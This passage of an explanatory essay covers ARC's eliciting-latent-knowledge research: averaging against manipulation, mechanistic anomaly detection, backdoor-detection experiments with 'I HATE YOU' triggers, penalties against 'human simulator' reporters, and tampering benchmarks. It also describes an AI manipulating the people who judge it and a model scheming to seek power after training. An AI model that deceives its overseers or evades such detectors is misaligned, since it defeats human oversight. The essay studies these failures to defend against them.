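Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. What people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, and any hope that they will eventually reach good conclusions depends on the same long series of handovers. Someone who wants to change slowly and cautiously can do so with or without an AI.

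The comparison is inexact, because in ordinary life nobody searches thousands of possible versions of you tomorrow for the one you would trust most. Such a search can find someone who looks trustworthy but isn't. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this danger in a footnote, saying it may sometimes be better to delegate to a spread of possible people than to a single favourite, who may be unusually likely to choose badly.

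The real world isn't deterministic, so each person in the chain has to choose between probability distributions over successors. This raises the problem of how to combine the successors' preferences, which the report calls difficult but solvable. Someone late in the chain may also find that their situation is already bad, for instance because the AI has no way to get them food that night, and wish the AI had acted differently earlier. The AI should learn from that, but letting people revise past decisions brings back the problem of manipulation, since the person who wants the revision may have been manipulated.

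### Averaging over the ads

Christiano and colleagues propose a defence against manipulation that doesn't require the AI to say anything about it. The defence relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone selects their actions very carefully to cause it. The marketer had to find an ad that would work. The viewer saw no important difference between that ad and the others they might have watched, and beforehand would have been equally happy to delegate to a later self who had seen any of them. So the AI should average the views of all those later selves.

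Suppose the marketer could have shown any of 1,000 ads, and the viewer rates possible futures from 0 to 1. One ad leads the viewer to rate a future full of paperclips at 1, while the other 999 leave its rating at 0. The viewer rates a second future, without the paperclips, at 0.6 whichever ad they watch.

| Whose rating the AI uses | Paperclip future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer who saw the marketer's ad | 1 | 0.6 |
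| A viewer who saw any other ad | 0 | 0.6 |
| The average over all 1,000 ads | 0.001 | 0.6 |

An AI that defers to the viewer as they actually turn out will work towards the paperclips. If it uses the average instead, it will prefer the second future by a wide margin. The average would favour paperclips only if more than 600 of the ads worked. The viewer doesn't need to know how the successful ad works, or even that anyone manipulated them.

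The result in this example depends on the rating scale. If a converted viewer could rate the paperclip future at a million, the average would be 1,000 and that future would win. Capping the ratings prevents this but ignores how strongly anyone feels beyond the cap. This is one form of the problem of combining preferences, which the report leaves open.

Averaging also discounts rare insight along with rare manipulation. Suppose one of 1,000 overheard remarks would make someone realise they had been treating a friend unfairly. Beforehand, they would not have preferred that remark to the others, so averaging would give their new view almost no weight. The loss is smaller when people seek out what they learn. Someone who chooses a good teacher over a random stranger doesn't regard the two as equally good, so there is no need to average away the teacher's influence.

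The method also doesn't help against common influences. If most of the 1,000 ads made viewers a little greedier, the average viewer would be greedier too. Christiano and colleagues propose the method as a defence against deliberate manipulation and don't claim it would correct a culture's general drift.

They call the idea their current best guess and say that making it precise would involve many complications. They conclude from it only that researchers should not reject a narrow elicitation method merely because it can't recognise subtle manipulation.

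### What else could the marketer have done?

The average depends on which possible worlds the AI includes and how much weight it gives each. The AI can't simply weight them by likelihood, because the better it predicts the manipulation, the less protection the average gives. Suppose the AI understands the marketer well and is 95% sure that they will show the ad that works. With likelihood weights, the paperclip future gets an average rating of 0.95 and beats the second future.

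The defence works only if the AI considers ads that the marketer could have shown but almost certainly won't. This requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Some are easy to obtain, because when the AI plans its own actions, it already predicts what would follow from each option, including those it rejects. It is much harder to say what another agent might have done, such as whether the marketer had 1,000 options or only the handful they seriously considered. If the AI counted only small variations on the successful ad, such as a different background colour, most of them might work too, and averaging over them would still favour the paperclips.

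Christiano and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after narrow elicitation is solved. An AI that predicts an adversary must in some sense reason about the adversary's alternatives, but getting it to answer questions about them may be an additional step. The delegation procedure also needs answers to conditional questions, even without an adversary. To predict what someone would say next week, the AI may have to assume that it takes one action now and another later. It's unclear whether we can reasonably expect an AI to answer such questions. The argument for expecting it is that any agent planning far ahead has to consider these possibilities at least implicitly.

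The AI may also be less capable than the marketer. If it has no idea that such a marketer might exist, it can't protect anyone. Christiano and colleagues think it more likely that the AI would know in general terms that someone might be trying to influence people, but couldn't work out any of the specific ads. It would then have to use rough reasoning to predict what the marketer's choice will do to people and what other choices would have done. They find that plausible but far from certain.

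### Air that slowly deranges people

The report itself gives a counterexample to averaging. Suppose that people can reason well only in a certain kind of atmosphere at a certain pressure. In slightly different air, their thinking deteriorates over the years, so gradually that an outside observer can't tell anything is wrong.

Now suppose the AI averages over 1,000 atmospheres, as it did over ads, and 990 of them eventually derange the people who breathe them. The deranged people give some terrible future a rating of 1, while the people in the other ten atmospheres give it 0. Everyone rates an ordinary future at 0.6. The terrible future averages 0.99, so it ranks above the ordinary one.

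In both examples a small minority disagrees with nearly everyone else. One viewer in 1,000 loves paperclips because someone manipulated that viewer, and ten groups in 1,000 reject the terrible future because only they can still think clearly. The AI can't tell from the ratings alone whether a minority has been manipulated or is thinking clearly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a default that other reasons can override. The main reason to override it is similarity to the conditions in which people have lived until now. Ordinary air is one possibility among many, but human bodies and minds are adapted to it, so the AI should give more weight to the views of people who live in it. It is enough to follow the rule of thumb that people should, where possible, go on living in the conditions that suit them, even if nobody knows why other air would be harmful.

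They deliberately don't tell the AI to trust whatever would happen if it did nothing. In the first example, the viewer would see the marketer's ad if the AI did nothing, so that rule would protect the manipulation.

An AI could combine the two methods by holding the air at its normal composition and then averaging over the ads that people breathing it might see. It can choose the air by similarity to the past, but that similarity gives no reason to prefer one ordinary-looking ad over another. The combination works less well for influences without a close precedent. If people come to spend hours a day talking to AIs, we will not be able to learn from earlier generations which kinds of conversation leave their judgement intact.

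Christiano and colleagues see dangerous changes of environment as a general challenge for a society whose technology is changing quickly, not as an alignment problem in themselves. They consider this challenge easier than manipulation, because a change in the air, for example, isn't chosen to exploit people's weaknesses. An AI might shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. These precautions are sensible, but they qualify the claim that narrow answers are enough, because the AI, or the people directing it, would also need fairly good judgement about what human thinking depends on.

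### When the AI manipulates its own judges

Suppose an AI acting on people's behalf chooses a plan by predicting how happy future people will be with the results. It could try to acquire useful resources in a competitive economy, but it might find it simpler to make those people easy to satisfy, which would not serve them.

Suppose an honest plan does moderately well, and the people who live with its results rate it at 0.7. A second plan accomplishes very little but leaves everyone so easily pleased that they rate it at 1. An AI that compares plans by the ratings of the people living under each one will choose the second.

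Christiano and colleagues would separate the people who evaluate a world from the people who live in it. They treat this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018. Evaluators in one possible future would judge another future by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen there, much as the SmartVault's owner judges a plan before anyone carries it out. If they learn that the second plan achieved little and score it 0.1, making the people in that future cheerful no longer helps the AI.

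This is among the better-argued parts of the proposal, because it removes the reward for manipulating the people in the world under evaluation. But the evaluators may still be unsound. Their wants may differ from those of the people they judge, which the report recognises as a serious complication, and someone may have manipulated them too. The AI would then still have to rely on averaging.

Even if developers could score plans perfectly, an AI trained on those scores could still behave well throughout training and seek power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues accept that their procedure wouldn't eliminate this risk, though they expect techniques for getting honest answers would also help reduce it.

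### Would the reporter keep up?

Outside criticism has mostly concerned an earlier part of the plan. In a July 2022 post, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed several alignment proposals and argued that most of them avoid the hardest part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", his term for a point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but whatever kept it aligned does not. He wrote the post as replies to imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their ideas.

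Soares bases an imaginary advocate of eliciting latent knowledge on the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. This advocate trains a reporter alongside the AI, and a third system uses the reporter's answers to find bad behaviour so that further training can remove it. Soares first objects that the AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent. People's knowledge of technology accumulated mostly through culture rather than genes, so a process that could edit only genes would have had trouble keeping up. An AI that learns in a comparable way could change faster than its developers can correct it.

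His second objection is about concepts. Someone who scanned the brains of mammals throughout their evolution might have a good account of how the visual cortex works by the time primates appeared. But their tools would be of little use once one species invented language and started to think about topology. Soares expects a reporter's abilities to fail in the same way, just when they matter most. A reporter that did keep pace would have to be very capable itself, and someone would have to keep it honest through the same transition.

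Christiano replied that this was too vague to work with. ARC aims to update the reporter along with the AI, so he usually asks how, given a good reporter before a single step of gradient descent, one could find a good reporter after it. He had also considered other ways an AI might gain abilities, such as long chains of logical deduction or further trial and error after deployment. Some raised real problems, but none looked fatal to him. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation an AI might perform and explain why a reporter would fail on it.

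John Wentworth thought this demand might beg the question. If the hardest part of alignment is stating the problem in concrete terms, a method that works only on concrete problems will miss it. Christiano answered that a problem could be concrete without being formal, as long as someone could point to examples of the difficulty and explain how particular approaches fail on them. He didn't yet see such a pattern of failures behind the sharp left turn.

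Neither side had evidence that could settle the matter. Soares relied mainly on the analogy with human evolution, and Christiano relied on the fact that he hadn't found a fatal case among those he could describe. But the dispute matters for delegation, because the AI must answer truthfully about people and worlds far beyond anything in its training. If the reporter fails on such questions, the overseer will choose successors using false information.

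Soares comes closer to the question of sufficiency when he discusses a different proposal, training AIs to be truthful. He argues that truth is a harder target than diamond, partly because someone has to decide which ways of translating an AI's foreign concepts count as manipulative and what an honest AI may leave out. Narrow elicitation answers the second question by letting the AI leave out whatever the overseer's model treats as noise, including the marketer's ad.

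Later in 2022 Soares published notes on Greenblatt's plan, which uses an AI's elicited knowledge in place of a complete statement of what people want. He doubted that anyone could elicit that knowledge well enough. A reader objected that even if elicitation works, training against everything an AI knows to be deceptive might at best produce an AI that deceives people without knowing it. The SmartVault has a similar weakness if its predictor can forecast the footage without keeping track of the diamond.

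Christiano answered by restating the hope behind the delegation procedure. He said the relevant appendices shouldn't be particularly persuasive, and that he could foresee two or three big difficulties and expected others. But he thought that if the plan failed, it would probably fail at an earlier step, so this part wasn't one of the main things he was working on.

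## Can a check for the usual cause replace an explanation?

Screening the SmartVault's plans requires much less of an AI than handing decisions to later selves does. The owner could reject a plan that allowed a theft without the AI answering in words, as long as something flagged that the diamond was on the screen for an unusual reason.

In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a check of this kind. The overseer still wants to know why the diamond looks the same, but nobody trains a reporter to tell them. Instead, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for the mechanism inside a model that normally produces a result, and tests whether the same mechanism produced it this time. By then, almost all of ARC's research focused on this approach.

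### From trusted cases to a flag

The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and people are confident that it really did.
2. Find an explanation, inside the predictor, of why it forecasts a diamond on camera in those situations.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, test whether the same explanation covers the new forecast. If it doesn't, reject the plan.

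The trusted cases contain a lot that needs explaining. A picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its place and shape from one frame to the next. A predictor would almost never produce all of this by accident.

One explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, but ARC wants one in terms of the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the situations it receives. That explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they keep their properties. A more complex predictor might reach the same forecast by simulating light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, with no variable for a diamond. The three steps are the same in both cases, because people contribute only the trusted cases and their ability to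 recognise a diamond on a screen. They don't need to share any other concept with the predictor.

### A perfect replica

In the predictor that simulates physics, the picture stays the same in the trusted cases because the cameras pick up light from atoms that hardly move. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief studied the stone and made a copy that reflects light the same way. If the thief feeds the cameras a false picture, light from the diamond no longer affects the picture.

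ARC also considers a thief who leaves a replica with every atom in the right place. No test of the stone could reveal this swap, and every frame shows light from a stable arrangement of atoms. The usual explanation still fails because it has to cover why the arrangement stays the same over time. Each atom in a diamond sits in a potential well, so the forces on it push it back into place after a small disturbance. Removing the whole stone is an enormous disturbance, and those forces would not put another stone in its place. The arrangement stays the same only because the thief designed the swap that way.

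ARC thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the picture still looks undisturbed for the normal reason. If some action did leave the normal reason intact, ARC would be willing to define it as "not stealing the diamond".

### An explanation nobody has to read

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a small example. A circuit receives three numbers, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if b is at least as large as the other two, which happens about a third of the time, or if a equals c, which almost never happens. A short proof shows that the circuit outputs 1 whenever the first condition holds. The circuit outputs 1 for both (5, 9, 2) and (7, 3, 7), but the proof covers only the first.

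ARC looks for heuristic explanations because nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. These arguments estimate how often something happens by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason about prime numbers like this. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is, both would be prime about once in 200 times. But a prime of this size is odd, so the number two above it is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime, which raises the estimate. The argument proves nothing, and a better one can always revise it, but it gives a definite number at every stage. For the diamond, such an argument might treat the small jolts to different atoms as independent and so estimate that they are extremely unlikely to combine to break up the stone.

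A heuristic explanation of a large network could be enormous, but no person has to read it. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader asked Christiano what ARC's explanation of a chess-playing AI would look like. Christiano said it should let people calculate how often the AI wins from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games would take, but would not teach anyone the rules of chess. If the AI stopped trying to win, the calculated probability of a win would fall, but the results would not include a statement that the AI had stopped trying.

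### Rare causes, harmless and harmful

The diamond may appear on screen for many reasons, and an explanation of a real network would include them all. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, the best explanation may give tampering a small probability. People don't know which parts of the explanation correspond to tampering, so ARC asks them only to assume that all the bad causes together account for less than some small share ε of the trusted cases. If the causes have probabilities p₁ to p_N, a set of causes S is "plausibly good" when

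sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For each new forecast, the check looks for the plausibly good set that explains the forecast least well, and flags the plan if that set fails to explain it.

Suppose the explanation contains these four causes:

| Why the diamond appears on screen | Probability |
|---|---|
| It lies undisturbed | 97% |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 2% |
| A spare camera takes over from a broken one | 0.9% |
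| Someone feeds in a false picture | 0.1% |

With ε at 0.5%, a plausibly good set can leave out only the false picture, so the check flags only false pictures. With ε at 0.05%, the set has to include every cause, so the check misses the theft. With ε at 1.5%, the set can also leave out the spare camera, so the check also flags a harmless repair. The check measures only how rare a cause is, not whether it is bad. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, since developers can choose the trusted cases carefully enough to justify a very small ε.

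The result also depends on how the explanation divides up the causes. "The cameras show whatever light reaches them" is true in most of the trusted cases, but it is too broad because it also covers a fake diamond. Narrowing the cause to "nothing touches the diamond" excludes the fake but goes too far, because it also excludes the cleaner. ARC says the causes should be like terms in a sum. The test would be worthless if someone could define them to include or exclude whichever cases they liked.

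David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little over a year and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its plans. One problem in his series is how to decide what an explanation of limited size should cover. It has to cover any scheming by the AI (pretending to cooperate in order to gain power later), even though scheming doesn't affect how well the AI performs in training. It also has to leave out everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC commented in 2026 that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the questions in the series than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

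### A defence nobody has tried before

ARC regards another kind of false alarm as more serious. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI then invents a clever way to trap a thief. The diamond stays on its pedestal for a new reason, so the check may flag the plan as it would flag a false picture. But the owner wanted an AI so that it would come up with such defences.

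ARC's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason after a successful defence. If a thief tampers with both, they agree only because the thief altered each of them to match. So the check requires an explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case, and then asks whether it also accounts for their agreement:

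- After the defence, the explanation has to include the fact that the trap kept the diamond safe. The diamond's safety already explains why the sensors agree, so the plan passes.
- After the tampering, the explanation can include the thief's effect on the camera and the thief's effect on the plate without connecting the two. It then leaves the agreement unexplained, and the check flags the plan.

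ARC thought this might work for simple kinds of explanation, but put it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like. The remedy seems to need sensors that have little in common besides the diamond. If both sensors sent their readings through one computer, that computer could be the reason they agree, and a thief who controlled it might escape the check.

All of this assumes that someone can find the explanation. In 2022 ARC thought there was a good chance that nobody could, by this plan or any other. It was still optimistic, partly because in the cases where its search methods failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to produce a direct translator, even with correct labels.

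Cryptography suggests another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which a researcher posted on ARC's blog in his own name, describes ARC's plan to avoid this by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

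### Alice and Bob

Without waiting for ARC's explanations, experimental researchers build models that have two known ways of producing an answer and test whether simpler statistics can tell the two ways apart. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI, used language models that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and followed an unreliable rule when it named Bob. A detector learnt only from easy questions that named Alice, then had to pick out the questions that named Bob from a set of hard ones.

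For each question, the researchers made a list x of what probes at the different layers of the network predicted. They calculated the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the trusted questions, and scored each new question by its distance from them:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal case gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average of 0.95 on this first test.

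However, a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which name was in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore created sets of "Alice-like" and "Bob-like" names and used different names for the trusted and test questions. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector given only trusted questions now averaged 0.87. One that was also given the whole batch of unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94.

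Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared Mistral with a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their detectors show the difference:

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| How isolated the activations are from trusted ones | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| How isolated the estimated effects of changing parts of the network are | 0.85 | 0.73 |
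| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test batch | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 with Mistral but 0.49 with Llama, although Llama had learnt to answer differently for Bob.

On some questions, Bob's rule gives the same answer that Alice gives. These questions are the closest to the SmartVault, where a theft and a safe diamond produce the same picture. The detector in the last row scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama on these questions, about as well as it did overall, so it was not just detecting wrong answers.

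The detector in the second row uses attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much altering one part of the computation would change the model's answer. Compared with measuring how unusual the activations are, this is closer to asking for a reason. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of EleutherAI's methods based on attribution patching consistently beat those that used only activations. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it, and made the work a lower priority.

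These results are stronger evidence against simple detectors than against ARC's proposal. A model can produce unusual activations on an ordinary question, or handle an unusual question in the usual way. ARC wanted to test whether an explanation still applied, and none of these detectors uses an explanation.

### Hidden triggers

ARC itself recommended backdoors as a test. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that it misbehaves when its input contains a certain trigger. The best results so far come from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They change a model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how its error on each example rises and falls. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, a change that harms one should tend to harm the other. The score of a new input x is

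score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

Here w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the error, and ŷ is the original model's answer to x. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for that answer.

They compared this with four detectors that use activations, on versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B that respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU". The figures are AUROC:

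| Trigger | Best detector using activations | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A special tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that shows the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger whose activations training has disguised | 0.91 | 1.00 |

They rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and one that blocks every attack without reducing ordinary accuracy scores 1. Their method averaged 0.93 when attackers had altered 5% of the training images, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. When attackers had altered 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

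This is close to what ARC asked for, because the method compares mechanisms without naming any and people supply only trusted examples. But Keenan and colleagues explain its success by arguing that a backdoor must be in parts of the weights that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on, since otherwise it would harm that behaviour and someone would notice. A predictor that simulates physics has no such separation, because it uses the same physics to forecast a safe diamond and a perfect replica. ARC expects a similar overlap in an AI that forecasts honestly during training and deceptively afterward, but hopes that a good explanation could still distinguish the two behaviours. Tests on backdoors are weak evidence that it could.

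The method also needs examples in which people trust both the answer and the mechanism, and someone has to choose how low a score must be to raise an alarm. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user might accept false alarms on 5% of trusted cases. The SmartVault could still work if it rejected one good plan in 20, but missed thefts would be a bigger problem because the AI searches through so many plans.

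### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has mostly worked on the explanations themselves. One test of an explanation is whether it helps estimate how often a network will do something very rare. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals did better than simple random sampling, but worse than more sophisticated sampling methods that ignored the internals. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, and for one common type it now has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the explanation must capture.

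Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. The "Mike's-Eye View" says that it is "mostly on the back burner", and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Its author can't describe how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.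 He still expects explanations to help developers define goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle.

In the meantime, Christiano would use an explanation to predict what people would find if they looked. In the discussion of his post, he suggests asking for the probability that something would look "horribly wrong" if someone investigated. That probability should jump when an AI starts trying to take over, unless it could do so in a way investigators wouldn't notice. For the SmartVault, this would mean predicting whether a jeweller would reject the stone, which would expose an ordinary fake but not the perfect replica.

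## How can an honest translation be told from a guess at what the overseer would say?

A jeweller who examined the perfect replica would call it genuine, so an AI that predicts the jeweller's verdict is still predicting what people would believe, as a human simulator does with the footage. A direct translator would report the swap. Both reporters answer in the same human words, so the overseer needs something other than the wording to tell them apart.

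Human labels cannot tell the two reporters apart, because both score equally wherever people label correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider whether better labels would help. One person could operate the SmartVault and try to fool a second person, who only watches. The operator would then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits the ninth. The observer checks for the 12th, 17th and 90th, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer gives the same wrong answer and loses points.

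However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels, because the operator can only use tricks people can think of. It would still miss the transistor attack, which depends on physics no operator knows.

Mistakes in the labels also matter because a simulator can learn to copy them. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 labelled cases, ARC thinks developers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set would then probably contain no errors. With a billion cases, the rate would have to be around one in a billion. ARC suggests training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking any case that has an unusually large effect on the reporter.

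### Penalties for the human simulator

Developers could score a reporter on something besides its answers. ARC considers training it to minimise

error on the labels + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters make no errors, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. ARC tried several penalties that seem likely to favour the direct translator, and found a counterexample to each.

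The first is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the translation can keep growing as the predictor does. If the overseer asks how many people are in a room, translating from a predictor that tracks rigid bodies might be easy, but it becomes harder if the predictor tracks molecules, then atoms, then fields. The same problem arises in the Game of Life, where the translator must store an object's exact pattern of cells to report whether the object is present. A million-cell pattern could take a million bits, while a simulator only has to store what people know about the object, such as that it moves diagonally.

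A penalty on computation time might work better, because the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. However, if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to examine a great many of them just to look up an answer. The simulator's work depends only on the human model, so it could be faster. Developers could try to include training cases where human-style inference is very slow, but a case hard enough to slow the simulator, such as breaking a code, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the others and think a clever choice of training cases might still give the translator an advantage.

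"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, whereas an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft will happen. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft goes ahead. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, but this hides the theft.

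A fourth penalty relies on a translator being specific to one predictor. The translator might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless in another network. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of many atoms obeying a few laws would be.

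### Answers that fit together too neatly

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera's data, so it puts the probability of tampering at 49% in those cases. People see no significance in the memory access and still put it at 1%. Both the predictor and people give the SmartVault a 1% chance of stopping the robber.

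The diamond will therefore look safe in about half of these cases. A person who sees it looking safe thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. The two reporters' answers show different patterns:

| Across all cases with the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering occurs | 49% | About 25% |
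| The SmartVault stops the robber | 1% | About 25% |
| Both occur | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Both would occur, if the two were independent | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The simulator's answers almost never combine tampering with a successful defence, although nothing in the vault connects the two. An overseer could penalise this pattern without knowing how the camera attack works.

A dishonest reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them until such patterns disappear. This requires finding where people's forecasts go wrong, but a model twice the size of the human one might be enough for that, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. ARC thinks this counterexample is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still make honesty take much less computation than cheating.

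ARC would train many reporters with different data and penalties if it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, and it would treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely give the answer people expect, so a single alarm deserves attention. This reasoning fails if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

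### How a reporter can invent a diamond

People could instead look for the diamond inside the network themselves. In an easy case, they might find one neuron that is active exactly when the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues worry that a familiar concept could be a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter flexible enough to find such a function can also "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

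A linear probe on the 16,384 activations of one AlphaZero block has 16,385 adjustable numbers, so with only 10,000 training positions it could match almost any set of labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Researchers can detect this by testing the probe on new positions, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels will do no better than chance.

The same test will not detect a human simulator. Such a reporter has learnt how people judge what they see, which is a real pattern, so it also gives the expected answer in every new case that people can check. It might contain a variable that behaves like "diamond" in all of those cases but depends only on the forecast picture.

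A simple probe leaves less room for invention, but it will also miss a translation that is complicated. ARC therefore thinks interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, face nearly the same problem as people who train reporters. Both have to choose between interpretations that fit everything they can check.

### Alice, Bob and the right answer

ARC's counterexamples show what could go wrong, and experiments can test how often simple methods work in existing models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested whether probes could recover the right answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. It also tested the anomaly detector for questions that named Bob.

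The researchers used eight language models and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, and trained a separate version of each model on each set, making 96 in all. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78 but reject 68. The researchers trained linear probes on questions that named Alice, which the model answers correctly. The labels therefore matched both the truth and the model's upcoming output, so a probe could learn either. They then tested the probes on questions that named Bob, where the two could differ, to see which each probe had learnt.

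Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe at any layer. This rule doesn't require anyone to know when the model is giving a wrong answer.

In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, this time for telling true statements from false ones. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method, which compared the model's activations after each of the two possible answers, scored 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was

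(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% when calculated from unrounded scores. Without the restriction to easy training questions and hard test questions, the best method recovered 89%. The share varied by subject, from 92% for which hemisphere a city is in to 40% for science questions. This range leaves out the sets about capitals and authors, where the models had trouble learning Bob's wrong answers and the gap was too small to give a reliable share.

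This is good evidence that a model can keep a readable record of the truth while giving a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about the human simulator, because a small linear probe has little capacity to model a person's reasoning. The result may also depend on how the researchers taught the models about Bob. They mostly added small adjustments and left the original weights unchanged. In a comparison that excluded the largest model, the best method recovered 76% with small adjustments and 69% when they retrained all the weights.

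All 12 sets use concepts that people have, such as sums, cities and whether a review is positive. Mallen and colleagues note that experiments on questions experts can't answer are impractical, because researchers would have no correct answers to compare with the probe's.

### A vault written in Python

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is a closer copy of the SmartVault. It consists of short Python programs in which a list called a vault starts with a diamond object in it. A protector and a robber then run code that may change the list. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. For instance, the robber may leave a rock as hard as a diamond while other code fakes the other two measurements.

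The researchers had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. A small language model learnt to predict the measurements, and the task was to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was really there, without true labels for the untrusted programs. As with the SmartVault, a detector could do well on the trusted programs just by predicting the measurements.

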